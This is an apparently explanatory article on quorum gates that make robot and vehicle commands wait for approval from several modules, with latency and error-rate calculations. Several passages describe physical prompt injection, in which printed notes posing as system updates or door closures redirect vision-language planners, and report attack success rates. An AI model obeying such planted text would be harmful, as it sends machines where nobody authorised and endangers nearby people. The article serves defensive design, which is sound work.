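# Quorum Approval of Control Commands in Robots and Vehicles

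## What a quorum gate is and how it works

A quorum gate is a component that passes a command to a machine's actuators only after enough modules have approved it. Actuators are the parts that produce movement, such as motors, brakes, steering gear and valves. A module is any unit of hardware, software or both that proposes a command or votes on one. Robots, driverless vehicles and aircraft can all use a quorum gate to prevent a single module from causing a dangerous movement on its own if it breaks down or an attacker takes it over.

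The approval rule is an *M-of-N threshold*, meaning that at least M of N modules must approve a command before it executes. The threshold is commonly 2-of-3. The *voter* is the part of the gate that counts or compares the modules' outputs. It can be a few lines of code, a small circuit or, as on the Space Shuttle, a hydraulic device.

### Where the gate sits

A robot or driverless vehicle runs in a loop. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, a planner selects an action, a controller turns the action into commands, and actuators carry them out. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models in robots, points out that the machine and its surroundings keep changing during the computation, so a target that was right when the planner chose it can be out of date before the actuators act on it. Every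 loop therefore has a *control deadline*, the latest moment at which a command can arrive and still control the machine properly. A quorum gate adds a step to the loop, and it has to finish early enough for the command to meet that deadline.

The software in the middle usually has layers that run at different speeds. For example, the Chinese carmaker XPENG has announced a shared architecture for its cars and humanoid robots. *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots* (Monika, 2026) describes one system that interprets goals and plans tasks, another that chooses how to respond to feedback from the surroundings, and a third that handles real-time control. A designer could put a check after any of these layers.

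A quorum gate belongs close to the actuators, after all the software that could still alter the command. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of resilience in computer-controlled machines, defines a *fault* as a deviation in a sensor, actuator or software signal, an *error* as the resulting wrong estimate of the machine's state, and a *failure* as the point when the error breaks a safety or mission limit. In one of the survey's cases, a single acoustic tone makes a drone's gyroscope resonate and give false rotation readings. These pass through the estimator into the attitude controller, and the drone loses stability. The gate goes last because it is a barrier between error and failure and does not prevent the original fault.

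### One decision in an invented yard truck

Yard trucks move trailers between parking slots and loading doors at warehouses and distribution centres. Driverless ones are entering service. Borrás (2026) reported in *Autonomous Orange* that the logistics company YMX would use a self-driving system from the start-up Outrider on its electric yard trucks, in customers' yards, under a five-year agreement. The truck described here is an invented example, as are its modules and figures.

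The invented truck moves at 5 m/s and its gate makes ten decisions a second, so the truck travels half a metre between decisions. Three modules can approve a command. The first is a learned planner, a neural network that uses camera images and the current job to propose where to drive. Its proposal counts as its approval. The second is a collision checker, which applies fixed rules to data from its own sensors. The third is a route-and-authority checker, which compares the proposed path with the trailer, door and lanes that the yard's dispatcher authorised for the job.

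One decision goes like this:

1. The planner picks the next stretch of path, and the controller turns it into a steering angle and a speed. The resulting command carries a number and a time.
2. Both checkers receive the command and the path it belongs to. The collision checker projects the truck's movement forward and tests whether it would come too close to anything its sensors have detected. The route-and-authority checker tests whether the path stays in the permitted lanes and leads to the right door.
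3. Each checker sends a vote, approve or refuse, marked with the command's number. An approval left over from an earlier command then cannot count for this one.
4. The voter counts approvals until it has enough or until the time for this decision runs out. A missing vote is not an approval.
5. If the count reaches the threshold, the gate releases the command to the steering, motor and brakes. If it does not, the gate starts a *fallback manoeuvre*, an action prepared in advance for the case where no command wins approval. For this truck it is a controlled stop.

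The gate can make two kinds of error. A *dangerous acceptance* lets a dangerous command through, such as one that keeps a truck moving when a worker steps out from behind a trailer. A *false refusal* blocks a safe command, perhaps because the collision checker classified a drifting plastic sheet as a solid object. Requiring more approvals generally makes dangerous acceptances rarer and false refusals more common.

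### How modules fail

The simplest breakdown is a *silent failure*, in which the module stops answering. An *erratic failure* is worse because the module keeps giving answers that are wrong. A clock is enough to detect silence, but detecting a wrong answer requires something to compare it with. The Space Shuttle's computers used both methods. *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (Sklaroff, 1976) describes a timeout test on the data channels and a comparison test in which each computer added up its critical commands and sent the sum to the others.

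Some erratic modules also send different messages to different receivers. This is a form of *Byzantine fault*, a fault with no limit on behaviour. For example, a module with a failing transmitter might deliver "approve" to one voter and "refuse" to another, and two healthy voters would reach opposite results. Rushby (1991), in *Formal Specification and Verification of a Fault-Masking and Transient-Recovery Model*, notes that nobody had recognised this class of fault before the investigations of SIFT, a research project on fault-tolerant flight computers, and that all earlier voting and synchronisation protocols were vulnerable to it.

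A *compromised module* is one under an attacker's control. Designers assume that it votes in the most harmful way it can, which can mean approving a dangerous command or refusing a safe one at the worst moment. Bulusu also distinguishes natural from adversarial faults, and adds that adversarial faults are often precise and intermittent, which makes them hard to tell from ordinary disturbances by statistics alone.

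A threshold can handle one bad module among good ones, but it may not protect against a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause makes several modules fail together. If three modules on the drone all took their rotation readings from the resonating gyroscope, all three could approve the same wrong command.

### Replicas and checkers

A voting module can be either a *replica* or a *checker*. A replica repeats the same computation as its neighbours, so that they can outvote it if it goes wrong. A checker judges whether a command proposed by another module is safe, an arrangement engineers call *doer/checker*. Testing whether a given path is clear is easier than finding a good path, and a simple program with fixed rules can often do the check.

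Replicas came first, as in the Czechoslovak relay computer SAPO, whose three arithmetic units ran the same calculation simultaneously and compared results, according to *Antonin Svoboda*, a biographical page on the machine's chief designer. The history *Mathematical Machines at ČSAV* dates the design to 1951 and the working machine to September 1957.

The scheme is usually called triple modular redundancy. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) described it as two-out-of-three voting applied at a low level inside a computer. They credited the underlying idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had called the voting element a "majority organ". Three identical modules feed a voting circuit, which passes on the majority value. Because each output is a 0 or a 1 and the number of modules is odd, there is always a majority.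 Lyons and Vanderkulk divided the computer into many small modules and tripled each one. They also tripled the voting circuits, so that one failed circuit would not necessarily stop the computer from working. They assumed in their analysis that modules fail independently.

Flight control extended the idea from circuits to whole computers. The Saturn V rocket's computer still contained three copies of each module. The Shuttle, as Sklaroff describes it, used off-the-shelf computers instead. During launch, re-entry and landing, four of them received the same data, ran the same flight-critical programs and sent out the same commands, while a fifth handled less urgent work. The final vote on the aerosurface commands took place in the actuator, where four servo channels, each taking commands from a different computer, pushed on one mechanism. A channel that pushed against the others caused a difference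 in hydraulic pressure, and if the difference lasted too long, the actuator bypassed that channel. With only two channels left, a disagreement put the mechanism in what Sklaroff calls a "standoff", because there was no indication of which channel was wrong.

Aircraft designers had a strong reason to prefer outvoting a fault to shutting down. Rushby notes that some military aeroplanes are unstable by design and cannot fly without computer control. A yard truck can stop, so refusing a command is much safer on the ground than in the air.

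Replication still has limits. Correct replicas can disagree. On the experimental AFTI-F16 fighter, the computers read their sensors at slightly different times, so ground tests sometimes ended with a channel declared failed although nothing in it had broken. A more fundamental limit is that, as Rushby states, identical channels give no protection against design faults, because a mistake in the shared hardware or software is present in every copy and all the copies fail together. For flight-control programs of the period, engineers could try to remove such mistakes in advance by specifying the control laws exactly and testing against the specification. This is much harder to do for a neural network that plans from camera images.

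### Why learned planners bring the question back

Foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, now do several of the jobs in the loop. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes them interpreting sensor data, planning tasks from spoken or written instructions, and in some robots producing the control commands directly. A planner that can read signs and door numbers is useful in a yard, but this ability also allows attacks, because anyone can print text and put it in front of the camera.

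Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how often printed notes could mislead a model on a sorting task. They photographed a robot's workspace with fruit, vegetables, coloured baskets and a printed note, then gave three vision-language models the photograph and an instruction such as placing a fruit in the blue basket. Some notes imitated an authority, for example by announcing a system update that sent all items to the red basket. Over 5,670 trials, including controls with a harmless note, the attacker's intended result occurred in 27.0% of attacks on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. These are older models looking at still pictures, and no arm moved, so the percentages are weak evidence about a truck with a current planner. The spread between models is perhaps more useful,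 since it suggests that resistance depends heavily on which model a builder chooses. In a test closer to the yard truck, *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports over 80% success against a model on a camera-equipped ground vehicle, with motion blur and changes in distance, lighting and text angle.

Copying the planner is a poor solution to this problem. Three replicas of one model, looking at the same sign, would probably make the same mistake from that common cause, and the voter would approve it unanimously. Training the model to ignore such signs helps, but Kim and colleagues argue that safety trained into a model leaves no barrier between its decision and the physical movement when the training falls short. They propose two checks outside the model: a decision gate that screens plans and an action gate that enforces physical limits on commands.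 Their position paper relies on architectural arguments rather than measurements, but it makes a convincing case for using more than one kind of check. A filter that checks only for collisions and excessive force cannot detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous in context, and a language model that could detect this may be too slow to prevent a collision.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) applies the same division to robots that take orders in ordinary language. In its example, a delivery robot has permission to carry a package to Room 101, but a malicious sign gives the destination as Room 103. A safety check may well accept the new plan, because the robot can reach Room 103 without hitting anything or breaking a speed limit, even though nobody authorised the trip. The design therefore treats the language model as an untrusted source of proposals and requires two separate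 gates to accept each action. One gate checks physical safety, and the other compares the action with a digitally signed mission. In 240 attack trials on two language models, the planners followed the false instruction 109 times, and the authorisation gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. This result is not very surprising, because a fixed program that compares a destination with a signed record ought to catch a changed destination. The paper also names harder cases, such as a signed mission that contains the wrong object or a robot that has mistaken one room for another.

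The same sign could send a truck in the yard to the wrong door. Suppose the truck's job is door 12, and someone has taped up a notice that door 12 is closed and trailers should go to door 21. The planner treats the notice as an instruction and proposes a path to door 21. The collision checker approves because the path is clear, and only the route-and-authority checker refuses. Under a plain 2-of-3 rule, approval from the planner and the collision checker is enough, so the truck sets off. The same rule would let the truck drive at a worker whom only the collision checker had detected.

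Replicas vote so that the majority can overrule a lone dissenter, which is probably broken. When checkers test different things, however, a lone dissenter may be the only module with evidence of the problem. The truck therefore needs a rule that prevents the other modules from outvoting either checker, although this means that one broken checker can stop the truck.

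## Choosing which commands need approval and how long it may take

Because approval takes time, requiring it for every signal would make a machine slow or even unstable. A designer therefore has to choose which commands need approval and calculate how long it can take. Neither of the yard truck's checkers may be outvoted, so a command that needs approval has to wait for both votes, even if one checker is slow.

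### Hazard, reversibility and deadline

Whether a command needs approval, and how long approval may take, depends on how much harm a wrong command could do, whether a later command could undo it, and how soon it has to take effect. A command is reversible here if a later decision can cancel it before anyone gets hurt. A steering angle that is wrong for a tenth of a second is usually reversible because the next decision can correct it, but uncoupling a trailer before its support legs are down is irreversible because the trailer drops.

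On this basis the truck's commands fall into four groups. The times are invented, like the truck.

| Command | Example | Can a later command undo it? | Time available | What the modules approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor setpoint | Current for the drive motor | Usually | About 1 ms | Limits, in advance |
| Trajectory | The next stretch of path | Yes, while there is room to stop | About 100 ms | The path, with its steering angle and speed |
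| Irreversible act | Uncoupling the trailer | No | Seconds, with the truck at rest | The act itself, just before it happens |
| Change of mission | Door 21 instead of door 12 | Yes, until the truck acts on it | Seconds to minutes | The new job |

The slowest commands can be the most dangerous. *GeoShield* (Cai and Phan, 2025) describes the 2011 rail crash at Wenzhou in China, where lightning disabled one train's communication equipment and a faulty control unit authorised a second train to enter the same track. The collision killed 40 people. The wrong command was a permission, issued several layers of control above any motor. Such permissions usually leave time for several checks, and sometimes for asking a person, so they are good commands to require approval for first.

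The same command can also belong to different groups depending on the machine's state. Opening a robot's gripper is harmless when the object it holds rests on a table, but irreversible when the object hangs over a bowl of water. The gate therefore has to check the machine's state as well as the command's name. Some commands, such as switching on the truck's warning lights, should not go through the gate at all, because wrongly refusing them would do more harm than wrongly approving them.

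### Why fast loops get their approval in advance

Delay does more than postpone a movement. A feedback loop measures an error and corrects it. If the correction arrives late, the error has already changed, and a very late correction pushes the machine further in the wrong direction. Engineers express the delay as an angle, the phase lag:

phase lag = frequency of the motion × delay

Suppose the servo that steers the truck has to correct motions of up to 10 radians per second. A gate that adds a 20 ms delay to the servo's control loop adds 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 radians of lag, or about 11.5 degrees. A typical loop might tolerate 45 degrees of added lag, called its *phase margin*, before it starts to oscillate on its own. The gate would use up a quarter of that margin, and a 79 ms delay would use up all of it.

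A given delay reduces phase margin more in a faster loop. A motor-current loop working at 1,000 radians per second loses 57 degrees with a 1 ms delay, so no practical vote can run inside it. The loop that keeps the truck on its path might work at 1 radian per second, where a 100 ms delay takes away less than 6 degrees.

Designers therefore usually require a vote on slow decisions and let the fast control loops run without one. Between votes on the truck's path, the servo and motor controller make small corrections to reach the approved steering angle and speed.

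Modules can also approve a set of limits. For example, for the next half second the truck must drive no faster than 5 m/s, stay within one lane and turn its wheels no faster than a given rate. A simple comparator next to the motor controller then checks every setpoint against these limits without another vote. This helps catch faults in the servo or motor software, which approving a path would miss because they occur after the vote.

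Approving movement in advance requires more space around the vehicle. A worker walking at 1.5 m/s covers 0.75 m in half a second, so a collision checker that approves half a second of driving has to keep the truck that much further from anyone who might walk towards it. Longer approvals allow for slower votes, but the wider margins lead to false refusals in a crowded yard. Every approval also needs an expiry time, or the truck could still move on an old judgement that a lane is empty after someone has walked into it.

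### Gates at three points in a robot's task

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies separate gates to tasks, actions and irreversible operations in robot arms that a general-purpose AI model controls step by step. A *task gate* checks the user's instruction and the camera images before planning starts. An *action gate* checks each movement or skill that the planner proposes. A *commit gate* pauses a long skill just before the gripper opens or the arm pours something, and checks the scene again. If the action gate or commit gate refuses, the planner has to propose something else or give up. Only the task gate can end the job directly. Each approval covers one task, action or operation, and the planner has no standing permission to move the arm.

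The commit gate exists because approvals go out of date. In one test, a person's hand enters a basket while the robot is carrying a knife to it. An approval given before the movement would be based on a scene without the hand. The commit gate monitors only gripper opening and pouring, so other dangers that arise during a long skill can go unchecked.

LEASH is a useful example of what to gate, but it is not a quorum because each gate has a single reviewer. The reviewer is a *decision model*, an AI model that returns a score instead of text. The task and action gates approve anything with a safety score above 0.5, while the commit gate requires only 0.3. The lower threshold for irreversible operations is surprising given their hazard, although scores for different questions may not be comparable.

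To test the system, Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark, RoboRisk, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a physical arm. Some instructions are harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone in a bowl of water. Others are acceptable, but the direct route is dangerous, such as carrying a cup of milk over a power strip. The remaining tasks involve sudden events, malicious notes in the scene, or facts from earlier in the conversation, such as an allergy. Human reviewers judged every run. They counted likely harm as well as actual harm, so carrying a knife over someone's hand counted as harmful.

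The table gives the share of runs that ended in harm. Each simulated figure comes from 276 runs.

| Planner | Simulation, without LEASH | Simulation, with LEASH | Physical arm, without LEASH | Physical arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | – | – |
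| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Harm fell for every planner, but the physical tests are too small to show that it disappeared. A planner that caused harm in 20% of runs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of causing none in 13 runs. The four planners that caused no harm on the physical arm also left two of the 13 jobs undone: moving a cleaver around a hand and putting a knife down next to a hand.

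It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the gates, because LEASH gives the planner a written safety policy that the planners in the comparison runs did not have. Zhu and colleagues did not test the policy and the gates separately because of the cost. In simulation, the task gate blocked about half of the harmful goals, and the two strongest OpenAI planners refused the rest. Zhu and colleagues report that over 99.9% of the actions and operations approved for those two planners were safe. But these planners proposed few dangerous actions, so the figure is weak evidence of how many the gates would catch. When the weaker GPT-6 Luna did the planning, at least 25 unsafe actions passed the action gate.

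A gate call took 1.5 to 2 seconds with the faster reviewer. A general-purpose model was more accurate as a task gate, but it took about 20 seconds per call in early tests and about 12 in the final summary. Runs with the faster reviewer averaged 249.3 seconds, only 1.66% longer than the 245.2-second average without LEASH. A task needed ten or more calls, which should have added at least 15 seconds, so the LEASH runs probably saved time elsewhere, perhaps by ending refused tasks early.

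The arm can wait this long because it can stand still. The yard truck travels 10 m in two seconds. A reviewer this slow could approve a new job or the uncoupling of a trailer while the truck is parked, but not steering.

### Building the latency budget

For commands that cannot wait for seconds, the designer adds up every delay that the gate introduces:

gate delay = sending the command to the modules + waiting for the last approval needed + agreement rounds × length of a round + verifying the votes + passing the command to the actuators

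The total has to fit before the control deadline, after sensing and planning have already taken their share.

In the truck, suppose that sending takes 2 ms, the voter allows up to 40 ms for the checkers, verifying and counting take 1 ms, and passing the command on takes 5 ms. There are no agreement rounds, so the gate delay is at most 48 ms. A worker may also step out just after one decision has begun, up to 100 ms before the next. The brakes could therefore receive a gated command 148 ms after the worker appears, not counting sensing time. At 5 m/s, the truck travels 0.74 m in 148 ms. If it brakes at 2.5 m/s², it then needs another 5 m to stop.

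The threshold mainly affects the wait for approvals. An M-of-N gate waits for the M-th approval, so a 2-of-3 gate can ignore its slowest module and a 3-of-3 gate cannot. Suppose that each module answers within 20 ms in 99% of cases, independently of the others, and that all of them approve:

- All three answer in time with probability 0.99³, or 97.0%.
- At least two answer in time with probability 0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01, or 99.97%.

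At ten decisions a second, the 3-of-3 gate would miss the 20 ms deadline about every 3.4 seconds, and the 2-of-3 gate about every 5.6 minutes. The truck's planner sends its approval with the proposal, but both checkers still have to answer. Both answer within 20 ms with probability 0.99², or 98.0%. The truck would therefore miss a 20 ms deadline about every five seconds, so the budget allows 40 ms.

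The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that votes are delayed independently, because a common cause such as a congested network or an overloaded shared processor can delay every vote at once.

### What agreement between replicas costs

Replicas need identical inputs, but a sensor with a Byzantine fault can give each replica a different reading, so the replicas have to exchange what they received and agree on one version. The truck avoids these agreement rounds because its checkers can work from different data and one voter counts the votes.

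*IGOR* (Loveless, Dreslinski and colleagues, 2021) examines how long this exchange takes in aircraft and spacecraft. Agreement despite *f* faulty replicas takes at least *f* + 1 rounds of messages, and each round must last as long as the slowest message might take. On the Ethernet networks used in aircraft, a single frame, the network's unit of data, can take 3 to 4 ms. The messages also grow from round to round. If four replicas must agree on 250 bytes, each must broadcast 2,250 bytes in the second round, which requires at least two frames. Agreement can therefore take more than 10 ms even when the system tolerates few faults. The total delay from sensor to actuator is often 1.5 to 2 times that of a system without replicas.

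IGOR recovers most of this time through *eager execution*, or computing before the replicas have agreed. Each replica runs the control program on readings from three redundant sensors at once, using a separate processor core for each, while the replicas agree on which sensor to use. They then keep that sensor's result and discard the others. The delay is roughly the longer of the computation and agreement times, rather than their sum. Loveless and colleagues tested this on a cluster of Raspberry Pis, small, cheap computers, with software that imitated an aircraft network. When the system had to tolerate one fault and computation took at least 10 ms, IGOR was as fast as a single unreplicated computer.

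Using some of the real flight software, they also simulated a 2019 test in which NASA's Orion capsule escaped from its rocket. The control loop ran every 25 ms and needed about 9.6 ms for its calculations. Conventional agreement added 10 ms, so the effect of one command came too late to inform the next calculation. The escape tower rocked back and forth instead of flying straight. This is the same problem as the phase lag in the truck's steering servo, but in a vehicle that cannot stop and wait. IGOR added no delay, and the vehicle was noticeably more stable.

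*CrossTalk* (Loveless, Phan and colleagues, 2023) reports that eager execution needs several processor cores and 3 to 5 times as much computation as conventional agreement. This later paper, largely from the group behind IGOR, presents a design that uses the two or three parallel copies of the network that many vehicles already carry. The design adds cables between matching switches in these copies and routes each sensor message across them, so healthy replicas get the same data without a further exchange. It needs 2*f* + 1 replicas, while IGOR needs 3*f* + 1.

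In another simulation of the Orion test, commands had to reach the actuators within 25 ms of the sensor reading. Both designs met this deadline when configured to tolerate one faulty replica. When configured to tolerate two, IGOR was several milliseconds late and the capsule separated at an unsafe angle. CrossTalk met the deadline with about a third of the processor time, but it depends on switches that may drop messages when they fail but never alter them undetected.

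Builders without aerospace networks can still synchronise replicas, but more slowly. Gujarati, Yang and Brandenburg (2022), in *In-ConcReTeS*, used four Raspberry Pis on ordinary Ethernet to synchronise hundreds of values every 50 to 100 ms while tolerating faults. They call the time that agreement and voting add before the next task can start a "confirmation delay". Synchronising every 50 to 100 ms might be fast enough for the truck's ten decisions a second, but it is too slow for the servo.

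Another way to save time is to act first and correct mistakes quickly. Cai and Phan designed GeoShield for systems spread over long distances, such as railways and power grids. It lets results take effect without first outvoting every fault, then detects the fault and restores correct operation, or switches to a safe mode, within a fixed time. This requires only *f* + 1 replicas of each task, while conventional Byzantine agreement on an unreliable network requires 3*f* + 1.

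GeoShield relies on physical slack, and Cai and Phan give tolerances of 500 ms for building controls and 2 seconds for a type of emergency load shedding in power grids. A truck near people has much less slack, since it travels 2.5 m in half a second. An irreversible act such as uncoupling a trailer has no slack, so approval has to come first.

### Two deadlines in the power grid

Deadlines can differ greatly even within one industry. Bommareddy, Khan and colleagues, in *Real-Time Byzantine Resilient Power Grid Infrastructure*, give 100 to 200 ms as the usual requirement in control centres, where operators supervise the grid remotely. In a substation the limit is 4.167 ms, a quarter of one cycle of the 60 Hz supply. A *protective relay* has that long to detect a fault, such as a short circuit, and order a circuit breaker to cut the power. The surge can damage equipment within a few cycles,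 and the breaker can take one to three cycles to interrupt the current.

Operators often let each relay open a breaker on its own, so a single compromised relay can cut off many customers. *Real-Time Byzantine Resilience for Power Grid Substations* (Bommareddy, Qian and colleagues, 2022) instead requires a quorum. The breaker acts only when *f* + 1 relays order the same action at about the same time, where *f* is the number of compromised relays the system is designed to tolerate. With four relays, the system can tolerate one compromised relay while another is out of service for a precautionary restart.

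Fitting the vote into 4 ms was difficult. Only the latest order to open or close the breaker matters, so the relays do not need to agree on a whole sequence of commands. Each vote carries the time, so an attacker cannot reuse an old one. In one version, the relays combine their votes into a joint signature, which works only if the votes are identical. The relays therefore round the time to the nearest millisecond, and each signs two votes, one for the current millisecond and one for the next, so a single exchange of messages is enough even if their clocks differ slightly.

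Bommareddy, Khan and colleagues then tested this version with a million actions in each set of conditions. Having a spare relay helped actions meet the deadline. On ordinary Linux with one relay stopped, the breaker needed approval from two of the remaining three, and no action was late. When another relay was also restarting, both remaining relays had to answer promptly. Eight actions in a million then missed the deadline, and the slowest took 7.6 ms, although the average rose by less than 0.1 ms.

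A designer who looked only at averages would have missed the late actions, and a short test could have missed them too, because some stretches of 100,000 actions contained none. With Linux's real-time option, the slowest action in any condition took 4.101 ms, less than 0.07 ms under the deadline. *ByzSec* (Bonebrake, Sebastian Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) reports that a related design met the performance requirements for protecting 345 kV equipment.

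### Emergency braking and the crash in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, found that Uber's software did all the driving on mapped routes, with one human operator on board to intervene. The car, a Volvo, had its own systems for avoiding collisions with pedestrians, but these were off while Uber's software was being tested.

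Uber's engineers had built in a pause before emergency braking, called "action suppression", so that the car would not brake violently at every false alarm. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system suppressed planned braking for one second while it alerted the operator. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so 0.2 seconds remained when the pause ended. The operator began to brake after the collision. At 45 mph, the highest speed that Uber allowed in its Tempe tests, a car covers about 20 m during a one-second pause.

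The one-second pause was a confirmation delay rather than a quorum, because no other module voted during it. It was only part of the cause, since the system had recognised the danger very late, and immediate braking might have reduced the force of the impact without preventing it. But a gate that requires several approvals before braking would create the same kind of delay for the same reason, which is to avoid acting on one module's false alarm.

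The yard truck should therefore need approval to move but not to stop. When the collision checker detects a worker, it can apply the brakes directly, without waiting for a vote or the next decision. This saves up to 0.74 m of travel under the budget above. In a yard this adds little risk, because a faulty or compromised checker could already stop the truck by rejecting commands. On a road with traffic close behind, a needless emergency stop can cause a crash, so a designer might require two sensors to agree before the hardest braking, provided they can do so within tens of milliseconds and gentler braking starts at once.

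## Setting the number of approvals

For each command that needs approval, the designer must decide how many modules have to approve it. Requiring more approvals makes dangerous acceptances less likely but false refusals more likely. Both rates are easy to calculate, and so is the protection that remains when an attacker controls one module.

### The two error rates

A module is sound if it works as designed and no attacker controls it. Let *p* be the chance that a sound module approves a dangerous command, and *r* the chance that it refuses a safe one. The calculation assumes that all sound modules have the same *p* and *r*, judge the same question, and make mistakes independently. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because modules that share sensors or training data tend to be wrong together.

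Under a 2-of-3 threshold, a dangerous command passes if two modules approve it or all three do. A particular pair approves while the third module refuses with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and three modules form three pairs, so:

dangerous acceptance for 2-of-3 = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* = 0.01 this comes to 0.000298, or about one dangerous command in 3,400. For any other threshold, the designer adds up the probabilities of every number of approvals from M to N:

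dangerous acceptance = sum, for *k* from M to N, of C(N, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

Here C(N, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* modules from N. A safe command fails when fewer than M modules approve it, which means that at least N − M + 1 refuse:

false refusal = sum, for *j* from N − M + 1 to N, of C(N, *j*) × *r*ʲ × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻ʲ

The table gives both rates for *p* = *r* = 0.01, first with every module sound and then with one compromised module.

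| Threshold | Dangerous acceptance, all sound | False refusal, all sound | Dangerous acceptance, one module always approves | False refusal, one module always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 2-of-2 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.000298 | 0.000298 | 0.0199 | 0.0199 |
| 3-of-4 | 0.00000397 | 0.000592 | 0.000298 | 0.0297 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.00000985 | 0.00000985 | 0.000592 | 0.000592 |

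Requiring two modules to both approve a command cuts dangerous acceptances to a hundredth of a single controller's rate, but doubles false refusals because either module can block a safe command. Adding a third module while keeping the threshold at two makes false refusals 67 times rarer and only triples dangerous acceptances, which helps explain why 2-of-3 is so common. These rates are per command, so at ten decisions a second even a small false-refusal rate can mean many stops an hour.

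### What one compromised module does

An attacker who controls a module can make it approve everything. Under 2-of-3, a dangerous command then passes if either of the two sound modules approves it by mistake, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199. The gate still blocks 98% of dangerous commands, whereas a lone compromised controller would send all of them to the actuators. But dangerous commands pass 67 times as often as with three sound modules, and twice as often as with one sound module working alone.

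The loss is so large because the gate gets its low error rate by multiplying small probabilities, and a hostile approver removes one of them. A dangerous acceptance takes two mistakes when all three modules are sound, with a probability of about 3*p*², but only one mistake when one approver is hostile, with a probability of about 2*p*. More accurate modules lower both probabilities but increase the ratio between them. At *p* = 0.001, the compromise raises the rate from 0.000003 to 0.002, a factor of 667.

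If *f* modules always approve, an M-of-N gate acts as an (M − *f*)-of-(N − *f*) gate of the sound modules. If they always refuse, it acts as an M-of-(N − *f*) gate. A 3-of-4 gate with one hostile module that always approves therefore works like a sound 2-of-3 gate, with the same dangerous-acceptance rate of 0.000298. If the hostile module always refuses, all three sound modules must approve, and the gate blocks about 3% of safe commands.

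A hostile approver can also be hard to notice, because an operator who watches only for needless stops would see fewer of them. Under 2-of-3, the probability of a false refusal falls from 0.000298 to 0.0001, since a safe command now fails only if both sound modules refuse it.

Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, simulated hostile votes in approval gates for software written by AI. Their gate had five validators, and the honest ones were right 70% of the time. When all five had to approve, 2.2% of bad tasks passed with three validators always approving, and 14.8% passed with four. These figures fit the loss of one factor of *p* per compromise. They are close to 0.15² and 0.15, as they would be if an honest validator approved a bad task 15% of the time. (An honest validator could also issue a warning, which did not count as approval.)

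Any validator in the simulated gates could also veto a task by issuing a "blocker", regardless of the other votes. When two of the five validators always approved, a majority rule combined with this veto passed only 2.2% of bad tasks. A plain 3-of-5 count with the same 15% error rate would have passed about 39%, so the veto stopped most of the bad tasks that the count alone would have let through. However, one validator that always issued blockers stopped every good task, whatever the threshold. The yard truck has the same tradeoff because neither of its checkers can be outvoted.

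A designer who does not know how many modules an attacker will control could average over the possibilities. *TRUST* (2026), a framework for decentralised AI services in which auditors vote, does this by giving each voter a fixed chance of being malicious. In its worked example, at least four of five human auditors must vote correctly. Each has a 10% chance of being malicious, and an honest auditor votes incorrectly 30% of the time. The paper reports a 0.847 chance of reaching this quorum, but its formula gives 0.391.

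An average dangerous-acceptance rate is a poor guide for setting a gate, even when it is calculated correctly. If an attacker had a one-in-a-thousand chance of controlling each module, independently, the average rate under 2-of-3 would be 0.00036, barely above the rate with no attacker. Once the attacker controls a module, however, the relevant rate is 0.0199, and the attacker can choose when to use that module.

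### Weighing the two errors

Neither error rate alone determines the best threshold, because a dangerous acceptance and a false refusal have very different costs and most commands are safe. Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, solved this problem for systems ranging from relay circuits to committees. In terms of the gate, the costs and frequencies combine into one weight:

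*w* = (share of commands that are dangerous × cost of a dangerous acceptance) ÷ (share that are safe × cost of a false refusal)

As long as a sound module is more likely to approve a safe command than a dangerous one, the best M is the following number, rounded up to a whole number and kept between 0 and N:

[ln *w* + N × ln((1 − *p*)/*r*)] ÷ [ln((1 − *r*)/*p*) + ln((1 − *p*)/*r*)]

With *p* = *r* = 0.01, this simplifies to N/2 + ln *w*/9.19. Suppose a gate has three modules judging the same question, and one in 100,000 proposed commands is dangerous. If accepting a dangerous command costs a million times as much as a needless stop, *w* is about 10 and the formula gives 1.75, so 2-of-3 is best. If it costs 100 million times as much, *w* is about 1,000 and the formula gives 2.25, so all three modules should have to approve. The higher ratio is plausible for a machine near people, where a needless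 stop might cost ten cents in lost time and a serious injury ten million dollars.

False refusals can erode operators' trust as well as waste time. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, warns that frequent false shutdowns in industrial plants make operators lose trust in a safety system, which they may then bypass. A threshold set very high for safety could therefore lead a yard's operators to bypass the approval gate entirely.

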